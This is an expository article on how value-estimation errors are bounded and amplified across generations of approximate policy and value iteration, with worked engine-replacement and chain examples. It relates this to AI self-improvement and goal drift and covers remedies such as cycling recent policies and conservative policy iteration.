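# How approximation errors amplify when policies design their successors

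## Policies, values and what it means to design a successor

Successor design is the process by which a decision-making system trains, selects or rewrites the system that replaces it. Game-playing programs have done this in a narrow form since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved its scoring of positions by playing against itself. Systems built on large language models now also revise their own prompts, training data and code. Every such system relies on slightly inaccurate estimates of what is good. The errors may hardly matter in a single step, but they can matter a great deal over a long chain of successors, because each successor builds on the one before it and an error can fade, accumulate or multiply along the way.

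The oldest mathematics of such chains comes from dynamic programming, a method for making decisions in sequence that Richard Bellman set out in 1957 and Ronald Howard extended in 1960. Its algorithms repeatedly turn one policy (a rule for what a system does in each situation) into a better one, and there are exact results about what happens when every round contains a mistake. Those results take the goal as given, so successors that inherit their goal from an imperfect predecessor need further theory. That theory borrows most of its vocabulary from dynamic programming.

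### An engine with two states

A Markov decision process models repeated choice using states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simplifies a bus-engine problem from the economist John Rust into an example small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager sees whether an engine has low or high mileage and either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine moves to high mileage half the time. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state, and the bus starts the next period with a low-mileage engine.

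With two actions in each of two states, there are four deterministic policies, including "never replace" and "replace at high mileage". To compare them, the manager needs each policy's value function, which gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards from each state. A reward t periods from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Here γ is 0.9, so a reward counts for 0.9 of its size one period from now and 0.81 two periods from now. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, the effective horizon, which is roughly how many periods ahead count. At γ = 0.99 it would be 100.

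"Never replace" is worth 2 from high mileage, because it yields 0.2 per period over an effective ten periods. From low mileage it is worth about 3.45. "Replace at high mileage" is worth 5.34 from low mileage and 4.31 from high mileage, and no other policy does better in either state.

### Two exact routes to the best policy

The Bellman operator, written T, turns any guess V about the values of the states into a new guess:

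(TV)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward and P is the probability of landing in state s′. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted average of the guessed value V in the next period, and T takes the largest such total over all actions. A policy that takes the maximizing action in every state is greedy with respect to V. The optimal value function V* is the only one that T leaves unchanged.

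Value iteration applies T repeatedly, and it works because T is a contraction, an update that brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state (the largest difference over all states is the worst-case norm), they differ by at most γd after one application, because multiplying by γ narrows the gap and neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can widen it. T leaves V* unchanged, so each round shrinks a guess's distance to V* by at least the factor γ. Starting from zero in the engine problem, Rawat finds worst-case errors of 4.34, 3.91, 3.47 and 3.12 after the first four rounds. The error needs 59 rounds to fall below 0.01, or 847 if γ is 0.99, but the greedy policy is already optimal from the second round onward, when the worst-case error is still 3.91.

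Howard's policy iteration takes bigger steps. It computes the full value of the current policy (evaluation), then switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to that value (improvement). Suppose the manager starts with "never replace", which has values 3.45 and 2. At high mileage, keeping the engine is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2, while replacing it once is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45, or about 2.61, so the next policy replaces at high mileage. A second evaluation gives 5.34 and 4.31, the greedy choice no longer changes, and the procedure stops. Howard proved that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old one was already optimal. Because there are finitely many policies, the procedure must end.

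That guarantee rests on steady improvement rather than contraction. Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, point out that the policy-iteration update is in general not a contraction in the worst-case norm, and they give an example in which a closely related update fails badly. There are two states, with rewards of 0 and 1 per period, and a policy can stay in its current state or cross to the other. One designer guesses that the first state is worth slightly more than the second, and another guesses the reverse. The first designer's greedy policy goes to the state with no reward and stays there, while the second's goes to the rewarding state. Under full evaluation at γ = 0.9, the values of the two policies differ by 9 in both states, however small the difference between the guesses.

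### Iterations as generations

We can read policy iteration as a model of succession, with each iteration as a generation of designers. The value estimate is the designer's judgement of how well things go under the current policy, and the greedy policy is the successor the designer picks based on that judgement. Some real systems fit this model closely. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games, as a fairly direct implementation of approximate policy iteration, in which a neural network estimates values and a tree search helps turn those estimates into better play.

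Because the method is approximate, each generation can go wrong in two places, and Scherrer and colleagues give each its own term in the equations. Evaluation error is the gap between a policy's estimated and true value. Improvement error is the shortfall from choosing a successor other than the one with the highest estimated value, for instance because the search covered too few candidates. Eliminating one error does not eliminate the other, since a designer can estimate values perfectly and still miss the best candidate, or search every candidate using bad estimates.

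The engine problem illustrates the first kind. Suppose the manager already has the optimal policy but estimates its value 0.13 too low at low mileage and 0.13 too high at high mileage, an error of about 3 percent. Keeping the worn engine then looks 0.003 better than replacing it, so the successor becomes "never replace". The true value at high mileage falls from 4.31 to 2. This loss is almost eighteen times the error, because the successor repeats the bad choice in every later period.

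If the next generation makes the same error of 0.13, the designer goes back to replacing at high mileage, because the true values of "never replace", 3.45 and 2, are too far apart for the error to change the choice. The generation after that stops replacing again. The chain alternates forever between the best policy and a much worse one, so a constant error need not produce a steady decline. Bertsekas describes such oscillation as a general tendency of approximate policy iteration, and a potentially very damaging one, since nothing guarantees that the policies in the cycle are good and there is often no way to check.

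The correspondence is limited because policy iteration changes only the policy and the value estimate, while the methods of estimating and choosing stay the same in every generation. AI systems that revise their own means of improvement can change those methods too. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the policy, the choices that govern how it learns, and the procedure that revises those choices. In their example, a coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. It could change its policy by adding an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. It could instead change the rule that selects its training examples, so that later policies learn differently. Pu and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement only if the agent also revises, and then reuses, its procedure for arriving at such rules. They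 contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which keeps its learning rule fixed.

A generation then has to contain more than a policy. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines the k-th generation as everything the system retains after k rounds: the model, the software around it, the improvement procedure and the store of experience. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes even more: a whole research operation that generates, evaluates, trains and deploys successors, possibly with human researchers. Under this broader definition, the designer is more like a laboratory than a model, and evaluation error includes any mistakes people make in reading test results.

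A successor that is better at its tasks is not necessarily better at designing the next successor, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues for current research agents. In dynamic programming terms, a better policy can have the same evaluation error as the previous one, or a larger error.

### Horizon and generations, performance and goal

The planning horizon and the number of generations are different quantities. A system with γ = 0.9 plans about ten steps ahead whether it has had one predecessor or a thousand. People confuse the two partly because they coincide in value iteration. When value iteration starts from zero, its k-th estimate is exactly the best discounted total achievable in k periods, so k is both the number of rounds of computation and the number of periods ahead. In policy iteration the two are separate, because every evaluation covers the entire future, and the manager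 in the example needed only two evaluations. In general, a longer horizon increases the loss from each mistaken choice, and more generations create more opportunities to make one.

The other confusion is between doing worse at a goal and having a different goal. So far the reward has never changed. The manager who drifted into "never replace" wanted what the first manager wanted but misjudged how to get it. Now suppose a successor inherits a slightly garbled reward in which replacement costs 1.2 instead of 0.5. "Never replace" is the optimal policy under that reward. The true loss is still 2.31, but better judgement would correct only the manager who misjudged. Even with perfect judgement, the successor with the garbled reward would find no fault with the policy and would pass that reward on.

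Goal drift is the difference between the goal a later generation pursues and the goal the first was meant to have. It needs its own measure, and some recent work tries to supply one. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, and tracked answer quality separately from a "goal drift index". On programming tasks, quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 with an average drift of 0.32, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704 with an average drift of 0.354, so the model changed its answers slightly more and gained much less. The index is a rough measure because it compares later answers with the first ones in meaning, wording, format and statistical profile, all of which can change without any change of goal. Sahoo and colleagues also concede that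 if the starting model is misaligned, the index measures distance from the wrong starting point.

### Three regimes

Much of the theory comes down to one inequality. Let e(k) be the error at generation k, in whatever unit suits the problem. Let a be the factor by which one generation multiplies the error it inherits, and b the most that it adds itself:

e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b

Applying this inequality repeatedly from k = 0 gives e(k) ≤ aᵏ·e(0) + b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹). How this bound changes with k depends on whether a is below, equal to or above 1. The table uses b = 0.01 and e(0) = 0, and shows the worst case, in which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

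| Generations | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When a is below 1, inherited errors shrink each generation, and the total levels off at b/(1−a), here 0.1. When a is exactly 1, the errors add up, reaching 0.5 after 50 generations. If they were independent and as often positive as negative, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.07. When a is above 1, each generation magnifies the errors it inherits, and the total grows exponentially.

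After ten generations, the values in the three columns are still close together. In an experiment of that length, ordinary measurement noise could easily hide whether a chain is about to converge or diverge.

Reducing b also has different effects in the different regimes. Halving it halves the ceiling when a is 0.9, but only delays the growth of the error by about seven generations when a is 1.1. The effect of the starting error fades when a is below 1 and persists when a equals 1. When a is 1.1, an initial error of 0.01 passes 1 within 50 generations even if nobody makes another mistake. However, the inequality gives only an upper bound. The error is sure to stay limited when a is below 1, and it may still do so when a is above 1, although this argument then supplies no ceiling.

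Approximate value iteration falls in the first regime. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) assumes that each application of the Bellman operator has an error of at most ε in any state. The operator shrinks the old distance to V* by the factor γ, and the new error adds at most ε, which gives the inequality with a = γ and b = ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the estimate ends up within 0.1 of V* however many generations pass. The policy that acts on the estimate can lose more, up to 2γε/(1−γ)² in the long run, which is 1.8 here.

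For goals, no Bellman operator guarantees that a is below 1. Sahoo and colleagues describe goal drift with a recurrence of the same form, in which a coefficient links drift to gains in quality. They conclude that drift levels off if the coefficient is below 1 and becomes unstable otherwise. But they assume this recurrence rather than deriving it from how the model revises its answers. Whether the coefficient is below 1 in real chains of models is an empirical question.

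The factor a can also vary between generations, especially where successors revise the improvement procedure itself. Whether errors stay limited then depends on the product of the factors over many generations. If a alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, an old error is multiplied by 0.99 every two generations, so errors stay limited. With b = 0.01, the ceiling is about 2.1, some twenty times higher than if a were 0.9 in every generation.

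## Theory: how much a small error at every step can cost

In the engine problem, value estimates that were off by 0.13 led the manager to stop replacing worn engines, which caused a loss of 2.31, almost 18 times the error. At γ = 0.9, a single choice of successor can magnify an error by a factor of at most 18, while a chain of successors can magnify it by up to 180. Both limits have short proofs, which also show where the magnification comes from.

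### One choice based on a faulty estimate

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) asked whether small errors in a value estimate could make performance arbitrarily bad. The question mattered because large problems have too many states for an exact table of values, so learning programs have to approximate the values.

Suppose an estimate V̂ is within ε of the optimal value V* in every state. Let π be the greedy policy for V̂, with true value V^π, and let L(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s) be the loss from following π instead of an optimal policy. Let z be the state where this loss is largest. In z, the optimal action is a, but π takes b. Let E_a[V] and E_b[V] be the expected values of V in the next state after taking a and b in z, respectively.

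Because π is greedy, b looks at least as good as a:

r(z,a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ r(z,b) + γE_b[V̂]

V̂ is nowhere more than ε below or above V*. Putting V* − ε on the left and V* + ε on the right gives

r(z,a) − r(z,b) ≤ 2γε + γE_b[V*] − γE_a[V*]

The loss at z is, by definition,

L(z) = r(z,a) − r(z,b) + γE_a[V*] − γE_b[V^π]

Substituting the previous line cancels the terms in E_a and leaves

L(z) ≤ 2γε + γE_b[V* − V^π] = 2γε + γE_b[L]

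No state has a larger loss than z, so E_b[L] is at most L(z). Therefore L(z) ≤ 2γε + γL(z), and

L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be ε too low for the state the right action leads to and ε too high for the state the wrong action leads to, and the γ appears because those states are one step away. Dividing by 1−γ accounts for the policy making the same kind of mistake at every later step. Singh and Yee therefore interpret the result as a loss of at most about 2ε per step.

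The engine problem reaches this limit exactly. The smallest error that changes the manager's choice is about 0.128, and the resulting loss of 2.31 is eighteen times that. Keeping a worn engine once instead of replacing it loses 0.231. The engine is still worn in the next period, so the manager makes the same choice again, and the loss adds up to 2.31 over an effective horizon of ten periods.

The same argument applies when the designer also misjudges every reward by up to δ, and Singh and Yee show that the bound then becomes (2γε + 2δ)/(1−γ). *Contractive Models*, a chapter of Bertsekas's textbook on abstract dynamic programming, gives a two-state problem that attains the original bound for any γ. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proved the original bound for agents that judge the next state by a general measure of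 risk instead of the plain average used in the standard theory.

A designer cannot compute ε without knowing V*, but it can apply the Bellman operator T once more and see how much the estimate changes. *Contractive Models* shows that if no state's value changes by more than d, the greedy policy loses at most 2d/(1−γ). In Rawat's engine problem, the second estimate from value iteration is 3.91 away from V*, which gives a Singh–Yee bound of about 70. Another application of T changes the estimate by at most 0.486, which gives a bound of 9.7, while the true loss at that point is zero.

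### A new error in every round

Approximate value iteration updates its estimate repeatedly, and each round adds a new error of up to ε. With a = γ and b = ε, the inequality limits the estimate's eventual error to at most ε/(1−γ). A policy that acts greedily on this estimate can lose up to 2γ/(1−γ) times that error, so its eventual loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ)².

Approximate policy iteration has the same bound, but it needs a different proof because its update is not a contraction. The proof here follows *Approximate dynamic programming* (2023), a set of lecture notes based on Bertsekas's work, with the signs reversed because the notes minimize costs.

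Let Vₖ be the true value of policy πₖ, and let V̂ₖ be the designer's estimate of it, which is off by at most ε. The successor πₖ₊₁ is greedy with respect to V̂ₖ. Let T be the update that uses the maximizing action in each state, and let Tₖ₊₁ be the update that uses the successor's action instead. Then Tₖ₊₁Vₖ is the value of following the successor for one step and πₖ afterwards.

**One step.** Swapping Vₖ for its estimate and back costs γε each time, and the two updates agree on V̂ₖ because the successor is greedy for it:

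Tₖ₊₁Vₖ ≥ Tₖ₊₁V̂ₖ − γε = TV̂ₖ − γε ≥ TVₖ − 2γε

**All later steps.** TVₖ is at least Vₖ, since the predecessor's own action is among the options. One step under the successor therefore costs at most 2γε compared with staying with the predecessor. A second step costs at most γ times that, and so on:

Vₖ₊₁ ≥ Vₖ − 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Vₖ − 2γε/(1−γ)

**Distance from the best policy.** The successor's value satisfies Vₖ₊₁ = Tₖ₊₁Vₖ₊₁. Combining the last two results gives

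Vₖ₊₁ ≥ Tₖ₊₁Vₖ − 2γ²ε/(1−γ) ≥ TVₖ − 2γε/(1−γ)

T brings Vₖ closer to V* by the factor γ. So if ℓₖ is the largest loss of πₖ in any state,

ℓₖ₊₁ ≤ γℓₖ + 2γε/(1−γ)

For all later generations, e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b, with a = γ and b = 2γε/(1−γ). This gives a ceiling of b/(1−a), or 2γε/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) thus comes from running a mistaken successor indefinitely, and the other from the mistakes of successive generations adding up. Both factors equal the effective horizon, so the bound grows roughly with its square:

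| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Error of the estimate in value iteration | Loss from one greedy choice | Eventual loss with an error in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2ε | 2ε | 4ε |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10ε | 18ε | 180ε |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100ε | 198ε | 19,800ε |

In the column for one greedy choice, ε means the distance from V*, while in the columns on either side it means the new error in each round.

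Improvement error raises the error bound more for policy iteration than for value iteration. Suppose the chosen successor is up to η worse than the best one, by the designer's own estimate. *Contractive Models* shows that this adds η/(1−γ) to the bound for value iteration and η/(1−γ)² to the bound for policy iteration. At γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the first bound and 1 to the second. Value iteration builds each estimate on the previous estimate, so a badly chosen policy affects only its own generation. In policy iteration, the next designer evaluates the badly chosen policy and builds on that evaluation. AI systems that train their own successors are closer to policy iteration in this respect.

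### A chain that attains the bound

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis constructed a problem in which approximate policy iteration loses this much, and Scherrer and Lesner showed that value iteration does too. The states form an infinite chain numbered from 1. State 1 has a single action, which stays there and gives no reward. In any higher state i, a policy can move down to state i−1 without penalty, or stay and incur a penalty of 2ε(γ − γⁱ)/(1−γ). Moving down is always optimal, so the optimal value of every state is zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the penalty is 1.8 in state 2 and 3.42 in state 3, and it approaches 18 as i increases.

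Value iteration starts from the exact values, which are all zero. In round k, the new error is −1 in state k, +1 in state k+1, and zero everywhere else.

After the first round, the estimate is −1 for state 1 and +1 for state 2. From state 2, moving down now looks worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying looks worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The greedy policy may break the tie by staying, and it then receives a reward of −1.8 in every period, for a total discounted loss of 18.

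In the second round, the update gives state 2 a value of −0.9, and the new error lowers it to −1.9. State 3 gets +0.9 because it leads to state 2, which was overrated, and the new error raises it to +1.9. The tie is now in state 3, where moving looks worth 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71 and staying looks worth −3.42 + 0.9 × 1.9 = −1.71. The policy again moves correctly from state 2, but it can get stuck in state 3, where the loss is 34.2.

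| Round k | Estimates for states k and k+1 | Penalty for staying in state k+1 | Loss from staying there forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and +1 | 1.80 | 18 |
| 2 | −1.90 and +1.90 | 3.42 | 34.2 |
| 3 | −2.71 and +2.71 | 4.88 | 48.8 |
| 10 | −6.51 and +6.51 | 11.72 | 117 |
| 50 | −9.95 and +9.95 | 17.91 | 179 |

Each state's value depends on the state below it, so the old errors move up one state per round and shrink by a tenth each time. The new errors are added to the same two states with the same signs. Only state k+1 ends up with the wrong action, because it is the only state where moving leads to an underrated state and staying keeps the policy in an overrated one.

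Policy iteration with the same errors goes through the same policies, but it shows more clearly how a mistake passes from one generation to the next. In the second round, the designer evaluates a predecessor that stays in state 2 forever, under which state 2 is truly worth −18 and state 3 is worth −16.2. With the errors added, these values become −19 and −15.2, and both actions in state 3 look worth −17.1. The designer corrects its predecessor's mistake in state 2, but it makes a bigger one in state 3 because it evaluates the move to state 2 as if the predecessor's mistake were permanent.

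The chain attains the bound, so no proof can lower it in general for this algorithm. Other algorithms can have a smaller bound, such as one that cycles through several recent policies instead of running only the newest.

### Why the number of generations drops out

In the chain, the loss grows in every round but never exceeds 180. It is 18 after the first round and 117 after the tenth, and it passes 90 percent of that ceiling in round 22.

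The bound depends on γ and ε but not on k, because in every generation T combines the inherited estimate, however distorted, with the same true rewards and moves the result toward the same V*. Old errors therefore lose a fraction 1−γ of their weight in each generation. If one generation of policy iteration at γ = 0.9 has an evaluation error of 0.1 and the others have 0.01, the extra error can add 1.62 to the next generation's loss, but only about 0.16 to the loss 22 generations later.

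In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) derive a bound of this kind for each round of policy iteration. After k rounds, the effect of the starting policy is scaled by γᵏ. The errors enter the bound as a running total, which is multiplied by γ each round before the newest error is added. A single policy that is unusually hard to evaluate therefore raises the bound only temporarily.

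All this assumes that the new error stays below the same ε in every generation, which can fail even when the reward is fixed. *Contractive Models* gives an example with two states and no choices. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and every reward is zero, so both values are zero. The designer can only represent estimates in which state 2 is worth exactly twice as much as state 1, written as pairs (x, 2x). Applying T to such a pair gives 2γx for both states. If the designer then picks the representable pair that fits best by least squares, weighting the states equally, the new x is 1.2γ times the old one. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 1.08, and an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 22 after 100 rounds, even though the designer could represent the correct answer, (0, 0), all along. The Bellman operator shrinks the error, but the fitting step enlarges it by more. The theorem does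 not show that each generation's error stays small, so someone has to establish that separately for a real system.

It also doesn't help if the reward changes as one generation passes it to the next, because T would then move each generation toward a different target.

### Cycles, and what changes if they stop

Policies may never settle down, even when their loss is bounded. The engine manager who repeats an error of 0.13 alternates forever between the best policy and one that loses 2.31. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explains why such cycles are common. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. If the evaluation method always gives a policy the same estimate, and the designer breaks ties consistently, each policy has exactly one successor. The sequence must therefore eventually return to an earlier policy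 and repeat from there.

The sequence of policies settles on a single policy only if it reaches one that is greedy for its own value estimate. Only optimal policies meet this condition when evaluation is exact, and there may be no such policy when evaluation is approximate. There may also be several cycles, and the starting policy determines which one the sequence enters.

Bertsekas suspected that cycling explained why approximate policy iteration did poorly at the game Tetris. Using 22 features of the board, it had reached average scores of a few thousand. A random search over weights for the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000, so policy iteration was missing good policies that were available to it. In his 2018 survey, Bertsekas mentions a later variant of policy iteration that played far better, which suggests that the earlier programs did poorly because of how they estimated values.

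If the policies do settle on some π, the bound improves a great deal. Since π is now its own successor, the one-step argument gives V^π ≥ TV^π − 2γε, meaning that no change to the first action could gain more than 2γε. Summed over all later steps, the most that any other policy could gain is

2γε/(1−γ)

The second factor of 1/(1−γ) disappears because the designer is no longer improving on a predecessor with different mistakes. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier falls from 19,800 to 198. Policies that almost converge get nearly the same benefit. *Contractive Models* shows that if two successive policies differ by at most ζ when judged by the current estimate, the bound is (2γε + ζ)/(1−γ). A designer can measure ζ directly, but not ε.

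Guestrin and colleagues found that policy iteration converged in all their experiments. Aggregation, which groups states and solves the resulting smaller problem, guarantees convergence. But policy iteration can still converge to a poor policy if the evaluation error is large.

### The worst case and the usual case

The 180ε bound is a worst case rather than a forecast. Bertsekas reports that such bounds are often conservative in experiments, where a few iterations tend to bring most of the improvement. To reach the bound in the chain, the errors must move up by one state in every round, with opposite signs on neighbouring states, and the penalties must match them exactly. If the errors of −1 and +1 stayed on states 1 and 2, policy iteration would alternate between the optimal policy and one that loses 18, a tenth of the bound.

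The bound gives no information when it exceeds the largest loss any policy could have. For the engine manager's error of 0.13, the long-run ceiling is 23.4, but the worst of the four policies loses only 10.3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, and the general bound drops below 100 only when ε is under about 0.005. Since values in such a problem can range from 0 to 100, evaluation would have to be accurate to about one part in 20,000. Few learned estimates are likely to be that accurate in every state. For long horizons, then, the theorem mostly shows that the loss has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of generations, and is little help in predicting how far below it a particular system will end up.

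A greedy designer picks whatever looks best, which favours options it has overestimated, so I would still hesitate to treat errors as random noise that mostly cancels.

A small loss can also be misleading, as Singh and Yee point out. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the starting point, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

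## Theory: what makes the error factor smaller

Only changing the procedure can lower the standard bound of 2γε/(1−γ)². A designer can keep old policies in use, change the policy more slowly, or arrange for errors to cancel or shrink. Each option requires memory, time or knowledge about which states matter, but the gains are large when the horizon is long. At γ = 0.99, keeping old policies in use is enough to lower the factor multiplying ε from 19,800 to nearly 198.

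### Running the last few policies in turn

Value iteration normally ends by running only its newest policy. Scherrer and Lesner run the last m policies in a cycle instead. The first action comes from πₖ, the second from πₖ₋₁, and so on back to πₖ₋ₘ₊₁, after which the cycle starts again. This makes the policy non-stationary: its action depends on the time as well as the state. Its eventual loss is at most

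2γε/((1−γ)(1−γᵐ))

With m = 1 this is the standard bound, and as m grows it approaches 2γε/(1−γ).

Cycling helps because of how value iteration builds its estimates. Round k applies the actions of πₖ to an estimate that round k−1 computed with the actions of πₖ₋₁, and so on back. The result can be a poor estimate of what πₖ would earn if it ran forever, but it is a good estimate of what the cycle earns. Let W be the true value of the cycle, and let |·| stand for the largest difference over all states. Unrolling m rounds gives Scherrer and Lesner's key lemma:

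|TV̂ₖ₋₁ − W| ≤ γᵐ·|V̂ₖ₋ₘ − W| + (γ + γ² + … + γᵐ⁻¹)ε

The first term is whatever was wrong m rounds ago, discounted by m steps. The second adds up the errors made since then.

The rest is short. In the long run, every estimate is within ε/(1−γ) of V*. If L is the largest loss of the cycle, V̂ₖ₋ₘ is therefore within ε/(1−γ) + L of W. Putting this into the lemma and adding the distance from TV̂ₖ₋₁ to V*, which is at most γε/(1−γ), gives

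L ≤ γᵐL + 2γε/(1−γ)

and solving for L gives the bound. Under a single policy, a bad choice can recur at every step, while in the cycle it can recur only every m steps.

| Policies in the cycle | Multiplier of ε at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,800 |
| 2 | 9,950 |
| 10 | 2,071 |
| 100 | 312 |
| 500 | 199 |

A cycle as long as the effective horizon, here 100, achieves most of the gain. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2018) shows that a cycle of this length always keeps the multiplier below 3.164/(1−γ).

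In the infinite chain that attains the standard bound, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the newest policy after 50 rounds stays in state 51 forever and loses 179. If it alternates with the policy from the round before, which errs in state 50 instead, it stays in state 51 only once, for a penalty of 17.9. The older policy then moves the system down to state 50, where the newest policy moves correctly. There are no further penalties, because each policy moves the system out of the state where the other would stay.

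Such luck isn't guaranteed. Lesner and Scherrer altered the chain so that the bad action sends the system up by m−1 states. The other m−1 policies in the cycle then move it back down to where it started, and the same bad action is taken again. This chain attains the new bound exactly for every m, so the multipliers in the table are the best possible for this procedure.

For value iteration, the designer only has to change which policy runs at the end. Policy iteration needs a bigger change, because the designer must evaluate the whole cycle in every generation. Scherrer and Lesner considered a version whose cycle contains every policy since the start. It has the best long-run bound, but new generations can be worse than old ones even without any error. Its bound after k generations also includes an extra term of 2(k−1)γᵏ times the largest possible value. At γ = 0.99, that term takes more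 than 1,200 generations to fall below 1 percent of the largest value. A fixed cycle length m avoids both problems. Replacing the oldest policy in the cycle then lowers the value by at most 2γε/(1−γᵐ), compared with 2γε/(1−γ) for a complete switch to a new policy.

Letting a policy vary over time helps considerably when the designer has inaccurate estimates, which is the case the theorems address, even though every problem of this kind has an optimal policy that does not vary. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer (2018) points out that, judged by the bounds, finding a good time-varying policy is no harder than estimating the value of one fixed policy. However, the designer has to store and maintain m policies.

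### Measuring errors where the successor will go

So far ε has meant the largest error across all states, which few designers can measure. A learning program fits its estimates to a sample of states, so it can measure only an average error. Lesner and Scherrer credit Rémi Munos with the first bounds for policy and value iteration that use average errors, and Farahmand and colleagues with later improvements.

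An average can hide a large error in a rare state, and the successor may visit that state all the time. The bounds account for this through concentrability coefficients. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, defines them with two distributions over states: μ describes where the system will start, and ν describes where the designer measures errors. Let c(i) be the smallest number for which

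probability of being in state s after i steps from μ ≤ c(i)·ν(s)

holds for every state s and every possible sequence of i policies. If some sequence of policies can reach a state that the designer never tests, c(i) is infinite.

For ordinary approximate policy iteration, the coefficients combine into a weighted average:

C = (1−γ)² · Σ (n+1)γⁿc(n), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The loss is then at most Cε/(1−γ)², up to a constant, where ε is how much worse the successor's action is than the best action, averaged over states drawn from ν.

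The engine problem shows where the coefficient comes from. Under the policy of replacing worn engines, the bus has high mileage in a third of all periods. If the designer measures errors under that policy and then switches to "never replace", the bus soon has high mileage in every period. An error at high mileage then counts three times as much as in the test, so c(i) approaches 3.

A small average error helps only if policies cannot concentrate the system on the states where the error is large. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 states equally often and finds an error of 1 in a single state, for an average of 0.001. If a policy can steer the system into that state and keep it there, C may be close to 1,000, and the bound is no better than before. But if randomness in the environment prevents any policy from putting more than 1 percent of its probability on one state, C is at most 10, and the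 error in the bound is effectively 0.01 instead of 1.

C is a demanding coefficient because it covers every sequence of policies, including absurd ones. Scherrer ranks several alternatives. The least demanding compares ν only with the states that an optimal policy visits. For any problem, some choice of ν makes this coefficient finite, even if C is infinite for every ν. However, the known guarantees for ordinary policy iteration rely on the more demanding coefficients, so a designer has to change the algorithm to use the least demanding one.

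### Changing the policy a little at a time

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such an algorithm, conservative policy iteration. Instead of switching to the candidate π′ that looks best, it mixes a little of it into the current policy π:

new policy = (1−α)·π + α·π′

In each decision, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and otherwise acts as before.

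Their analysis rests on what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. The advantage A^π(s,a) is how much better it is to take action a once in state s and then follow π than to follow π from the start. For any predecessor π and any successor σ,

value of σ − value of π = (1/(1−γ)) · average of A^π(s,a) over the states and actions of σ

where later steps count less in the average, according to γ. To see why, follow σ and add up the discounted advantages, each of which is r + γV^π(next state) − V^π(this state). Every V^π term cancels against its neighbour except the first, so the sum is the total reward of σ minus the value of π. In the engine problem, the advantage of keeping a worn engine is −0.231, and dividing by 1−γ gives the familiar loss of 2.31.

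The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that the successor visits, and before the switch the designer has data only from the predecessor. Mixing keeps the two sets of states similar. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the predecessor's states, and let M be its largest expected advantage or disadvantage in any state. Kakade and Langford proved that

gain ≥ (α/(1−γ)) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγM/(1−γ(1−α)) ]

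The penalty inside the bracket shrinks with α, so any candidate with a positive 𝔸 improves the policy if the step is small enough, even if the candidate chooses badly in some states. With a complete switch (α = 1), the penalty has the same form as in greedy policy iteration.

The steps can be very small. If values are rescaled to lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an average advantage of 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. This step size is for the worst case. In practice, Scherrer suggests searching for a larger one or using a small fixed α.

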